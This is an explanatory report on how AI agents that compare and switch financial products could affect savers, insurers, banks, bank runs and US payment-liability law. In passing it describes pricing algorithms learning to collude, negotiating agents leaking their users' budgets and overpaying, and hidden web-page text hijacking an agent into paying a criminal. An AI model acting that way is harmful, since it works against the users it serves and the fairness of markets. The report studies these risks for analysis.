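| Share of buyers who compare | Average margin they pay | Average margin the others pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | £76 | £81 |
| 50% | £45 | £55 |
| 80% | £18 | £27 |
| 95% | £5 | £10 |

Here, people who don't compare gain a lot from those who do, and the benefit grows gradually as more people compare. But Armstrong finds that this benefit disappears if sellers can charge the two groups different prices. Buyers who compare then get the policy at cost, and the others pay the full £100 margin, whatever the size of each group.

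His model also suggests that an agent that charges a fee will never be used by everyone. When 95% of buyers compare, comparing saves each of them only about £5. If an agent cost more than that, some users would cancel it and rely on the competition that other people's agents had created. A free agent could spread further, although people who already get a fair price have little reason to set one up.

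Capping prices could weaken competition in the same way. Suppose comparing costs £5 and most buyers spend about £10, including that cost. A new rule then limits the margin to £25. The possible saving from comparing becomes too small to justify the £5, so nobody compares and both insurers charge the full £25. Armstrong points to American credit cards between 1979 and 1989, when average interest rates were often higher in states that capped them. The economists who found this pattern thought the caps had given lenders a common price to settle on, so less searching is only one possible explanation.

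### Britain's ban on higher renewal prices

Since January 2022, the UK has barred home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, written for the FCA, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) examined the results using millions of policies sold between 2019 and early 2024. The average prices below are not adjusted for inflation.

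| Customer | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers roughly halved, from £95.38 to £49.17, almost entirely because prices rose for new customers. The remaining gap doesn't prove that insurers are breaking the rule, since the two groups differ in other ways.

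In motor insurance, the ban widened the price gap between new and loyal customers, as intended. New customers are more likely to make a claim, so they should pay more. Before the ban, the two groups paid similar prices because insurers were charging loyal customers too much for their level of risk.

Claims also became more expensive during this period, so the averages alone can't show the ban's effect. Chan and colleagues therefore compared groups of policies where insurers had raised prices steeply for loyal customers with groups where they had not. They estimated that the ban lowered motor prices by £6.63 per policy, with a range of £0.68 to £12.59. That is only about 1% of the average premium, but it would save drivers £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had predicted. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices.

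The ban therefore shifted costs between customers more than it changed the average price. People who switched every year lost many of their cheap deals, while loyal customers largely avoided price increases they would otherwise have faced. The data covered policies, not people's circumstances, so Chan and colleagues could not tell whether those who benefited were mainly vulnerable customers or wealthy ones who had never bothered to shop around.

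Customers kept looking for better deals, though they might have stopped under a price cap. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of customers leaving their insurer fell from 26% to 25% in home insurance and rose from 39% to 40% in motor insurance. Customers still had a reason to compare insurers because the rule only limits price differences within each firm.

Insurers may have found ways round the ban. Chan and colleagues describe "brand cycling", in which a firm launches a cheap brand, waits until it has enough customers, raises everyone's price and starts again with another brand. A firm can also relabel its existing policy "Gold" and sell new customers a cheaper "Bronze" one. The number of basic "essentials" car policies listed by the comparison site GoCompare almost tripled after the ban, though this may also reflect demand from households short of money. An agent could move its user to the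 cheaper brand, but this wouldn't help loyal customers who don't have an agent.

British savers have no similar protection. In 2020 the FCA consulted on making each bank pay a single easy-access rate to everyone who had held an account for more than a year, but it didn't introduce the rule. Without such a rule, other people's use of agents may do little to raise rates for savers who stay in old accounts.

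### Other ways providers could protect their profits

Some good offers exist only because some customers make mistakes. Imagine a card company with 100 customers, of whom 40 forget to move their debt when an interest-free period ends and pay £200 each in interest. Competition leads the company to spend this £8,000 on better introductory offers, worth £80 per customer. If agents remind 20 of the 40 to move their debt, the company has only £4,000 to spend and cuts the offer to £40. The 20 people who got a reminder are £160 better off. Everyone else loses £40, including the 20 who still forget.

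Armstrong calls this a "ripoff externality". Agents would remove an unfair subsidy, but the people still paying for it would be worse off than before. In *Refinancing Cross-Subsidies in the Mortgage Market* (2024), Jack Fisher, Alessandro Gavazza and colleagues estimated that British households who are slow to refinance subsidise those who act promptly, and that on balance money flows from poorer households to richer ones.

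Providers could also make their prices harder to compare. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (2009), Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison studied this among American retailers that sold computer memory through a price comparison site. A retailer that charged 1% more for the cheapest memory could lose 20% or more of its sales. Retailers therefore used cheap listings to attract shoppers, then persuaded many of them to buy a better version at a higher margin. Some had earlier advertised memory for $1 and charged $40 for shipping.

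An agent can counter the shipping trick by adding up the full cost. In one of the models Armstrong describes, forcing two sellers to use the same format drives their prices down to cost. Agents could have a similar effect by converting every offer into the same terms. Insurance exclusions would be much harder to convert than interest rates, so insurers would have a reason to compete on low premiums while cutting cover. Mills also expects firms to use more bundles and loyalty schemes to keep customers and their agents.

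Providers could also charge each person a different price. Before the ban, most British insurers used complex techniques to estimate which customers were least likely to switch, and factored this into renewal prices. Agents could make that easier. If an agent identifies itself when it asks for a quote, the provider knows that someone is comparing prices. It could then quote agents a low price and charge people who apply themselves a high one, which would bring back the two-rate bank.

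A less obvious risk is that sellers' own pricing software might learn not to compete. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to collude, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the higher price.

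There is some evidence of this outside simulations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only when both appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices. Petrol stations can also watch a local rival more easily than a bank can watch a whole market.

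It seems natural that customers' agents would break up such an arrangement by rushing to any seller that cut its price. Armstrong shows why they might not. With more active customers, a seller gains more by undercutting its rivals, but it also suffers more in the price war that follows. In his model, the two effects cancel exactly, so the number of active customers makes no difference. The number of sellers does. High prices can last if:

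value of profit in the next period ÷ value of the same profit today ≥ (number of sellers − 1) ÷ number of sellers

Two sellers can keep prices high if each values the next period's profit at least half as much as this period's, but ten sellers would have to value it at least 90% as much. Dozens of British banks take savings deposits, which should make high prices harder to sustain. But if pricing software reacts within minutes, the next period comes so soon that its profit is worth almost as much as this period's.

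### Why insurance and credit are different

Some customers cost an insurer far more than others, so insurance prices can get worse if agents help people sort themselves by risk. This is less of a problem for savings accounts, because it matters little to a bank which saver holds a given £10,000.

Suppose 100 people have health plans with generous extra cover. Claims on this cover average £1,000 a year for the 50 who are healthy and £3,000 for the 50 in poor health. The insurer can't charge by health, so it charges everyone £2,000 to break even. The healthy people think the cover is worth only £1,500, but they keep it through inertia. Then agents persuade 40 of them to drop it. Claims among the remaining 60 people average about £2,670, so the price rises to match and more people may leave.

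Each healthy person who left chose sensibly, since they were paying £2,000 for cover worth £1,500 to them. But the cover cost only £1,000 to provide, so society loses £500 of value for each of them. The people who pay the higher price are also mainly those in poor health.

Benjamin Handel found this effect in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013). He studied a large American employer that changed its health plans and made everyone choose again. In later years, employees kept their plan unless they asked to switch, even though prices had changed. Handel compared their choices with those of new employees and estimated that inertia cost the average employee about $2,000 a year.

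He then simulated a policy that removed three-quarters of the inertia. With prices held fixed, people chose better plans and were better off. But when prices adjusted to who was in each plan, healthy employees left the generous one and its price rose. The damage from this sorting doubled, and employees as a group were worse off than without the policy.

That result doesn't hold everywhere. In *Regulation of Insurance with Adverse Selection and Switching Costs* (2016), Maria Polyakova studied American prescription drug plans for older people and found that inertia helped keep risks badly sorted among plans. More active choice would have made consumers better off. The effect of agents therefore depends on how people are already sorted, and on how regulators set prices and subsidies.

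British car and home insurance should be less vulnerable than the employer's health plans, because insurers already charge by individual risk. The problem could grow if agents have information about their users that insurers lack or aren't allowed to use. For example, an agent could detect from a user's spending that she had started visiting a clinic, and advise her to buy more cover before an insurer found out.

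Credit has a similar sorting problem, and applying can also hurt the borrower. When someone makes a full application for a loan or card, the lender usually runs a "hard" search of her credit file, which other lenders can generally see for at least a year. Several hard searches close together can lower her credit score because they may suggest that she badly needs money. An eligibility check normally uses a "soft" search, which other lenders can't see.

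An agent should therefore run soft searches widely and make a full application only once it has found a good deal. Limiting full applications matters most before a large loan. If applying for a card to get a £50 bonus raised the rate on a £200,000 mortgage by 0.1 percentage points, the borrower would pay about £200 more in the first year. In the US, many credit scores count several mortgage or car loan applications within a few weeks as one, but not credit card applications.

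If agents applied for credit constantly, lenders would find it harder to tell careful shoppers from people in financial trouble. Lenders might give less weight to recent applications, which would help borrowers, or they might offer fewer bonuses and reject people who switch often. Either way, an agent that considers only the next offer could damage a good credit record that its user will need later.

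### Who would use an agent, and who wouldn't?

The benefits would also depend on who uses agents. Mills identifies four groups in the FCA's April 2026 survey, based on how confident people are in using AI and whether they trust it to admit what it doesn't know or avoid misleading them.

| Group | Share of adults | Confident in using AI? | Aware of its limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 19% | Yes | Less so |
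| Cautious | 31% | Yes | Yes |
| Over-reliant | 7% | No | Less so |
| Sceptics | 43% | No | Yes |

Even if everyone except the sceptics used an agent, only 57% of savers would be active through agents. The bank in the opening example would still make about £150,000 by paying 1%, three times what it would make by paying everyone 4%. Many sceptics would have to start using agents before that bank changed its rate. But some sceptics already switch accounts without AI, and attitudes may change quickly as people see what agents can do.

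The cautious group seems best placed to gain, because its members are willing to use AI and likely to question it. Optimists may save more at first, but they are more likely to accept a poor recommendation. The over-reliant group is only 7%, but that is nearly 4 million adults who trust AI's answers without feeling able to use it well.

Many of the people with the most to gain may not use agents. Mills reports that 45% of adults saw no benefit in using AI for everyday money management, and 24% said nothing would encourage them to use it. These people were generally older and on lower incomes. Only 11% of AI users paid for it outside work. A subscription is hard to justify on a small balance, so if the best agents require one, wealthier savers will get better comparisons as well as higher returns.

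### Do better agents get better deals?

Two experiments tested whether a stronger AI model gets better terms when both sides use agents. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, cars and homes, for up to 30 rounds. Both agents had the list price. The buyer's agent also had its user's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the seller's cost.

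In the baseline, one strong model, DeepSeek-R1, acted for both buyer and seller. When a weaker model bought from it, the buyer paid about 1% to 2% more. When a weaker model sold to it, the seller received 7% to 14% less. The average sale was over $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect home sales. Across the wider experiment, the seller's model also affected the discount more than the buyer's did. If this carries over to finance, a bank could gain more from a strong agent than its customers could.

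Some buyers' agents did worse when their users had more to spend. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 3% or less for most of the others. These models are now old, but a borrower would still be wise not to tell her agent the highest rate she would accept unless the agent needs it.

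In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's staff had Claude agents buy and sell real personal belongings for them in December 2025, with $100 each to spend. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without checking back with their users. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market. In two of the four markets, it randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

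For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial because the average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

The volunteers were Anthropic staff trading second-hand goods, so the result is only a rough guide to finance. Used goods have no standard price, which leaves more room to bargain. Most savings accounts have a published rate that every customer gets, and a better negotiator can't change it. Agents are more likely to bargain over insurance renewals, some loans and offers to customers who are about to leave. If a stronger agent cut a borrower's interest of £600 a year by 2%, the borrower would save £12 a year, which would cover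 little of the cost of a subscription.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. On a scale where 4 meant the deal was fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. People who don't notice a worse result would have little reason to change agents, like the borrower steered to a more expensive loan.

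## What would constantly moving deposits do to banks and borrowers?

A bank has to find the money for any extra interest it pays savers. Inactive deposits keep its costs down, and much of its lending also depends on them.

A saver can withdraw her £10,000 from an instant-access account today, but her bank may have lent it to someone who will take 25 years to repay a mortgage. This works because few savers leave at the same time, and new ones replace most of those who do. Savers also accept less interest than the market rate. The bank therefore gets cheap funding that tends to stay for years, although savers could legally withdraw all of it tomorrow.

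If market rates jump, a bank's old long fixed-rate loans earn no more than before, while its savers could demand much more. In *Banking on Deposits* (2021), Itamar Drechsler, Alexi Savov and Philipp Schnabl explain how American banks have mostly avoided this problem. Banks change their deposit rates by much less than market rates change, so their interest costs are almost as steady as their income from fixed-rate loans. Banks with steadier deposit costs also tend to hold longer-term loans and bonds. On this account, a bank can safely make long fixed-rate loans because its savers are inactive, and agents would weaken that protection by moving savers' money.

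### What happens if 30% of the money moves?

Suppose a small bank has £100 million in deposits, from 20,000 customers with an average of £5,000 each, and £8 million from its shareholders. It has lent £80 million as mortgages and keeps the other £28 million in cash and government bonds. It earns 4% on the full £108 million and pays savers 1%.

Agents then move 30% of the balances to accounts paying 4%. The money may go to a better account at the same bank, or it may leave and the bank may have to pay 4% to replace it. Either way, the average cost of deposits becomes:

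70% × 1% + 30% × 4% = 1.9%

| Yearly income and costs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income from loans, bonds and cash | £4.32m | £4.32m |
| Interest paid to savers | £1.00m | £1.90m |
| Staff, branches, technology and bad loans | £2.00m | £2.00m |
| Profit before tax | £1.32m | £0.42m |

The bank loses about two-thirds of its profit. If 44% of the money moved, it would lose all of it.

Savers gain the £900,000 that the bank loses, so the country as a whole is no poorer. Moving profits from banks to savers is the aim of competition. The country becomes poorer only if the change has further effects, such as a sound business failing to get a loan or a bank collapsing.

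### Who would pay for it?

Shareholders would bear the cost first, and banks in general can afford it. The industry made a record worldwide profit of $1.3 trillion in 2025, according to *Global Banking Annual Review 2026* (Kapoor, Ledbetter and colleagues, 2026). But banks also use profits to build up the capital that absorbs losses on bad loans, so a bank that earns much less may have to lend more cautiously.

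The small bank could try to recover the whole £900,000 by charging mortgage borrowers more, but it would need to raise their average rate by about 1.1 percentage points, or £2,250 a year on a £200,000 loan. It probably couldn't do this, because borrowers on fixed rates have a contract and new borrowers can go to a lender that has always paid its savers 4%. The bank also had little reason to lend cheaply before. If it can earn 4% on government bonds, it will want more than that from a risky borrower, however little it pays for deposits.

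This reasoning suggests that most loans would cost about the same, but it assumes that banks can easily replace the deposits they lose. In an earlier paper, *The Deposits Channel of Monetary Policy* (2017), Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl found that when the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates, banks that lost more deposits also cut their lending more, including to small businesses. Agents would mostly move money between banks, so other banks could do some of that lending. But a shop whose local bank knows it well may still find it hard to borrow from a bank that doesn't.

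Long fixed-rate loans are the most likely to become more expensive. Suppose market rates rise by two percentage points. Before agents arrived, the small bank would have raised its deposit rates by 0.6 points, which would have cost £600,000, and it had chosen its loans so that its income would rise by the same amount. Now the rates on 30% of its deposits rise by the full two points, so its costs rise by £1.02 million. The extra £420,000 wipes out its remaining profit. The bank could avoid this risk by offering more variable-rate mortgages, which would pass the risk to borrowers, or by buying protection in financial markets and charging borrowers for it.

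Banks could also recover some of the cost by charging for current accounts. Most British current accounts have no monthly fee, partly because banks earn money on the balances. The small bank could recover its £900,000 by charging each customer £45 a year. A customer whose agent moves £10,000 to a rate three points higher would still be £255 better off. Anyone with less than £1,500 to move would be worse off, and so would everyone without an agent. The largest British banks have to offer basic accounts to people who can't get a standard one, which would protect some of the poorest customers if those accounts stayed free.

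American banks have already responded to a loss of income by charging more customers for their accounts. In 2011, new rules cut the fees that large banks could collect on debit card payments. *The Impact of the Durbin Amendment on Banks, Merchants, and Consumers* (Vladimir Mukharlyamov and Natasha Sarin, 2019) found that the share of basic current accounts without a monthly fee fell from about 60% to about 20%, and that the new fees were paid mainly by poorer customers, who couldn't keep enough in the account to avoid them.

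### How much money is at stake?

Muse's launch in September 2026 prompted a series of estimates of how agents could affect banks. The Financial Times counted $1.6 trillion of interest-free deposits at three US banks and estimated the possible effect of agents on bank share prices, according to The Investor. The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents threaten bank profits* reports a Reuters calculation for American savings accounts. The Business Index's *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026) gives McKinsey's figure for Britain, and Mukherjee's column *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (2026) gives one of McKinsey's global figures. Bloomberg's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025) reports an earlier one.

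| Estimate | What it measures | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, $1.6 trillion | Deposits that pay no interest at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo | None, as it is a current total |
| Financial Times, $500 billion | Fall in the value of US banks | $20 trillion of deposits always goes where it earns most |
| Reuters, $79 billion a year | Extra interest on $3.8 trillion in US savings accounts | The average rate rises from about 1.9% to 4% |
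| McKinsey, £700 billion | Money that could leave low-interest UK accounts | A broad definition of "low-interest" |
| McKinsey, $65 billion | Banks' net interest income at risk worldwide | McKinsey's "base case" for household and business deposits |
| McKinsey, $170 billion | Possible fall in bank profits worldwide | Banks don't adapt |

The $1.6 trillion and the £700 billion are deposits that might move, so the loss to banks would be far smaller. If all £700 billion moved to accounts paying three percentage points more, savers would gain £21 billion a year. The £700 billion is more than twice what Spring found in British savings accounts paying up to 1.5%, so it probably includes current accounts, where people need some of the money for bills.

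The two American estimates of losses are similar when both are expressed as yearly profit after tax. The $500 billion is a one-off fall in the banks' value, and The Investor says it is probably too high because banks would fight back. If investors value a bank at ten times its yearly profit, that fall corresponds to about $50 billion a year in lost profit. Reuters' $79 billion would be about $60 billion after tax at 25%.

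Both depend heavily on where rates start. *AI kan ge bankkunden makt över sparräntan* (Andersen, 2026) cites another Reuters article that puts the average US savings rate at 0.4%. Raising that to 4% would cost banks $137 billion a year. The lower rate may be an average of what banks advertise, and the higher one an average of what they pay on the deposits they hold.

McKinsey sells advice to banks, so it benefits when they worry about change, but its $65 billion estimate is believable. That would be only about 5% of the industry's 2025 profit. According to Computer Weekly, McKinsey counts $23 trillion worldwide in current accounts that pay no interest. If a tenth of that moved to accounts paying 3%, savers would gain $69 billion a year.

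*Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, from the American investment firm Apollo, warns that agents could soon move household cash out of current accounts paying 0.1% and into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. According to 金融界's *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026), Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, wrote that if every household did this, banks could lose much of the cheap deposits that fund their loans, which would be a problem for the whole financial system.

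Apollo lends to companies and sells investment and retirement products, so it could gain both borrowers and savers if banks weaken. "Every household" is an extreme assumption, since only 20% of British adults said they would use an agent that acts alone. And two of the companies Slok names as paying more, SoFi and LendingClub (now called Happen), own banks. *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money* (Beliūnas, 2026) argues more convincingly that agents threaten banks' profits long before their deposits, because most of the cash never leaves the banking system.

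In *Wall Street Just Admitted The Economy Relies On Theft*, the journalist David Sirota (2026) reads Apollo's warning as an admission that the system can't survive paying savers fairly and so depends on fleecing them. "Theft" is a strong word for a rate that banks publish, but he is right that Apollo describes a gain for savers as a disaster.

Earlier services suggest that deposits would move over years. Yu'e Bao, a Chinese investment fund that people could join through a payment app, launched in 2013 and had attracted $268 billion by 2017, according to McKinsey. That was about 3% of Chinese household deposits. McKinsey also reports that Raisin, a European savings marketplace, has attracted more than $80 billion, which it places with over 250 banks.

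### Could agents cause a real bank run?

A real bank run starts when savers fear that their bank will fail. The small bank could pay out its £28 million of cash and bonds quickly, but if it had to sell £80 million of mortgages in a hurry, it might get only 85% of their value, or £68 million. It would then have £96 million to repay £100 million of deposits. If savers leave slowly, everyone gets paid. If they all rush, the money runs out before the last ones are paid, so any saver who expects others to leave has a reason to go first. By this logic, which Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out in 1983, fear alone can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived.

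Digital banking has already made deposits more mobile. In *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"*, Naz Koont, Tano Santos and Luigi Zingales compared American banks with and without well-used apps. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, deposits left the digital banks faster, and the cost of keeping the rest rose more. Insured deposits behaved similarly, so these customers were mostly seeking better rates. The effect was larger at banks that also offered brokerage accounts, which gave customers an easy place to move their money. An AI agent would make it just as easy to move money to any bank or fund it could access.

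A bank walk can make a bank more vulnerable to a run. Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology companies, had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, according to Datos Insights' *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking’s Trust Infrastructure*. That was about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed it that day.

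Ordinary households played a small part in those events. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner used payments data to identify 22 American banks that suffered runs that month. Large institutional depositors seem to have driven the runs. More than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, and many of its customers knew one another and had the same investors. Agents could link millions of unconnected savers in a similar way, by acting as a shared adviser that reacts to the same news for all of them at the same moment.

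If 30% of the small bank's money belonged to users of one agent, and a false rumour led that agent to move their money elsewhere, the bank would lose £30 million at once. It has only £28 million in cash and bonds. A model update might also trigger such a withdrawal, since the mock-shop experiment found that an update could change which brand an agent chose most often.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in a speech on *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026) that agents might detect a better rate or signs of trouble and move deposits automatically. That would leave banks and regulators less time to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Barr thought a run could develop in minutes, but he was describing a possible scenario, not an actual run (Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor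 Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs*, 2026). The economist Simon Johnson told a US congressional hearing that deposits could leave in "seconds, not minutes" (Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*). The Bank of England has also warned that AI "could amplify volatility", though its concern was trading and payments (Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*).

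None of this can happen quickly with the agents now on sale, most of which can't move savings between banks. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical hurdles and savers' inertia as reasons not to expect it soon. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thinks Apollo's idea may be slightly premature.

### What would slow a run down?

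Deposit insurance removes most of the reason for a bank run. Most people hold far less than the limit of £120,000 in Britain or $250,000 in the US, so an agent that accounts for the rules would find that almost none of the small bank's savers could lose money, though they might lose access to it for about a week. A person would probably accept a small risk of that to avoid the trouble of moving, but an agent can move the money with almost no effort. Caution that protects one saver from a fake bank could therefore hurt a sound bank if a million agents withdraw money because of the same doubt.

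If a saver has only one bank, an agent also has to open an account elsewhere before it can move the money, and the identity check will delay the transfer. This will happen less often as people who use agents build up accounts at several banks.

Banks can limit how much a customer transfers in a day. Such limits would have slowed the companies withdrawing money from Silicon Valley Bank, but a limit high enough for normal use won't stop a household from moving £10,000. A bank that suddenly lowered its limit in a crisis could also frighten its remaining customers. Banks can also use limits to protect their profits, as China's largest banks did in 2014 when they cut how much customers could transfer to Yu'e Bao.

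Raising rates helps a bank keep deposits that agents would otherwise move for a better return. Banks survived the 2023 runs by borrowing money and then paying depositors more, according to Cipriani and his colleagues. But one extra percentage point on all its deposits would cost the small bank £1 million a year, more than twice its remaining profit. Higher rates also do little to reassure customers who think the bank is about to fail. A central bank can help more in that case by lending against the bank's mortgages so it doesn't have to sell them cheaply.

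Regulators could make banks hold more cash and bonds, but banks would then have less to lend. International rules generally assume that between 3% and 10% of household deposits would leave during a month of severe stress. If regulators decided that agents made a 40% outflow realistic, the small bank would need £40 million in cash and bonds instead of £28 million, leaving £12 million less for mortgages. The higher interest the bank pays goes to savers, but the reduced lending could be an overall loss unless another lender made those loans.

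Fixed-term and notice accounts are a cheaper solution, and agents could make them more popular. Many people keep all their savings in instant-access accounts because they aren't sure when they will need the money. An agent that has seen two years of the saver's spending might work out that she needs instant access to only £3,000 and put the other £7,000 into a one-year account that pays more than the 1% she gets now. Her bank would then know that the £7,000 was staying for a year, whereas now she can withdraw all £10,000 at any time.

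## Who bears the loss when an agent gets it wrong?

An agent that manages fixed-term savings can withdraw them too soon. Suppose a saver has £20,000 in a fixed-term account paying 4%, with nine months left. Her agent finds an account paying 4.5% and moves the money. She will earn about £75 more over those nine months, but closing the old account early costs her 180 days' interest, or about £395, leaving her about £320 worse off.

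Suppose instead that the agent sends the £20,000 to a fake savings bank. She could lose about fifty times as much as in the penalty case, yet she may have a better chance of getting the money back. This is because payment law has long dealt with theft, but gives much less protection to a customer whose bank correctly carried out a foolish instruction.

### When is a transfer unauthorised in the United States?

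Americans' main protection is Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts. It normally requires the bank to refund unauthorised transfers. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a transfer as unauthorised only if someone other than the customer started it, that person had no actual authority to do so, and the customer received no benefit from it.

An American saver in the penalty case would probably fail this test, even if she had told the agent never to touch the account. The money went to another account in her name, so she benefited from the transfer, and she had agreed to the penalty when she opened the old account. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may end up covering the losses from agents' mistakes, because the errors they must correct include "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. But a bank that sent the right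 sum to the right account can reply that it made no error.

The customer clearly received no benefit from the $20,000 sent to a fake bank, so that case depends on whether the agent had authority to send it. Regulation E has an exception for transfers by anyone the customer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other way into the account. The official commentary applies this to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. If she gives her brother her password to pay a $100 bill and he spends $5,000, the bank owes her nothing.

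The exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. If she phones the bank on Monday to say that her agent no longer has permission, and on Tuesday the agent uses a stored password to send $20,000 to a stranger, that transfer is unauthorised. If she had deleted the agent's app without telling the bank, the bank could argue that it was never notified.

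When a transfer is unauthorised, a consumer's own loss is usually small. The US federal rule *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, published in the eCFR, limits her loss to $50 if she contacts the bank within two business days of learning that her means of access is lost or stolen, and to $500 if she takes longer. She must also report any unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. If she doesn't, she can be liable for the full amount of later thefts that a prompt report would have prevented. Carelessness, such as writing her PIN on her debit card, doesn't raise these limits, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*.

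### Is software a "person"?

Lawyers disagree about whether an AI agent fits the exception. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, calls it "largely settled" that a user who gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows, unless she has told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats the question as open, including what happens when an agent exceeds its authority or a criminal takes it over. The association represents retail banks, which would gain from Goodwin's reading, so its doubts are somewhat more credible. Rosenberg and Mumgaard, writing for another law firm, also leave open whether a payment beyond the user's limits is authorised.

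Much of the doubt comes from the word "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, such as a company or a trust. Software is neither, so a customer could argue that she never gave her password to a "person" and that the exception doesn't apply.

However, this argument can undermine the customer's claim, because an unauthorised transfer must also come from a person other than the customer. If the agent is only a tool, the bank can say that she made the transfer herself, as if she had pressed the button. The bank can also say that she gave her password to the company behind the agent, which is legally a person. This second reply works against a user of Meta's Muse, but not against someone running open-source software on her own laptop, because no company receives the password.

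The user's best argument for a refund may be that the criminal made the transfer. In the CFPB's example, a fraudster hacks into a customer's phone and uses her mobile wallet to take money. The transfer is unauthorised even though she set up the wallet herself. A criminal who takes control of an agent through prompt injection does something very similar. A fake bank that merely advertises a high rate is closer to an ordinary scam in which the victim sends the money, and Regulation E generally doesn't cover those. If an agent lost $20,000 to a fraudulent website, its user might therefore get a refund only if the site contained hidden instructions.

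| What happened to the $20,000 | Probable treatment under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| A thief steals her password from the agent's supplier and uses it himself | Unauthorised |
| A fraudster's fake agent tricks her into giving it her password | Unauthorised |
| Hidden text on a web page makes her agent pay a criminal | Disputed, but she has a good argument |
| Her agent believes a fake bank and pays it | Disputed, and harder for her to win |
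| Her agent sends the money after she has told the bank to stop accepting it | Unauthorised |

The user's protection also depends on the payment method. For credit cards, Regulation Z limits her loss from unauthorised use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to do so. This exclusion is broader than the one for bank transfers, so it could cover more of an agent's transactions and leave her liable for them. In practice, card networks voluntarily promise that cardholders won't pay for unauthorised transactions. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that an agent looking for low fees might choose a newer payment method without such promises, such as cryptocurrency. The user might save a dollar but lose her right to a refund, without knowing that the agent had made that choice.

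Regulators and courts have done little to clarify this. In November 2026, Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents under either regulation.

### What the banks changed in November

Hong reports that Jamie Dimon called outside agents "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" in October. He was talking about security, but a bank also risks having to pay when a customer disputes a transfer, because American law makes the bank prove that she authorised it.

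Several banks have since tried to settle the matter by contract. Citi added a section on third-party AI agents to its online user agreement in November. The section cautions customers against using them, and customers who do so anyway accept a long list of responsibilities, some of which are hard to reconcile with the CFPB's account of the law.

| Citi's November 2026 terms | The CFPB's account of Regulation E |
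|---|---|
| Citi considers "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You" | This is right for a person who exceeds the authority she gave, but there is no guidance on software |
| If her login details leak from the agent, Citi treats whatever anyone does with them as authorised too | A transfer by a hacker who stole her details from a third party is unauthorised |
| Citi has no obligation to investigate whether an action was valid, even if it conflicts with her instructions | A bank must promptly investigate an error that a customer reports |
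| She is responsible for the agent's misreadings and for actions beyond its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law" | No agreement can take away rights that the law gives her |

The second row shows the clearest conflict. US law prohibits contracts that waive a consumer's rights over electronic payments, and the CFPB treats even the attempt as a violation. Citi could respond that a customer who ignores its warning has given the agent real authority, but that argument hardly applies to a thief who later steals the password. But the CFPB's answers are only guidance, and a court could disagree.

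Terms that a court wouldn't enforce can still save a bank money, because a customer who reads that she is responsible for everything her agent does may never ask for a refund. The terms also apply to sole traders and small businesses, whose business accounts Regulation E doesn't cover.

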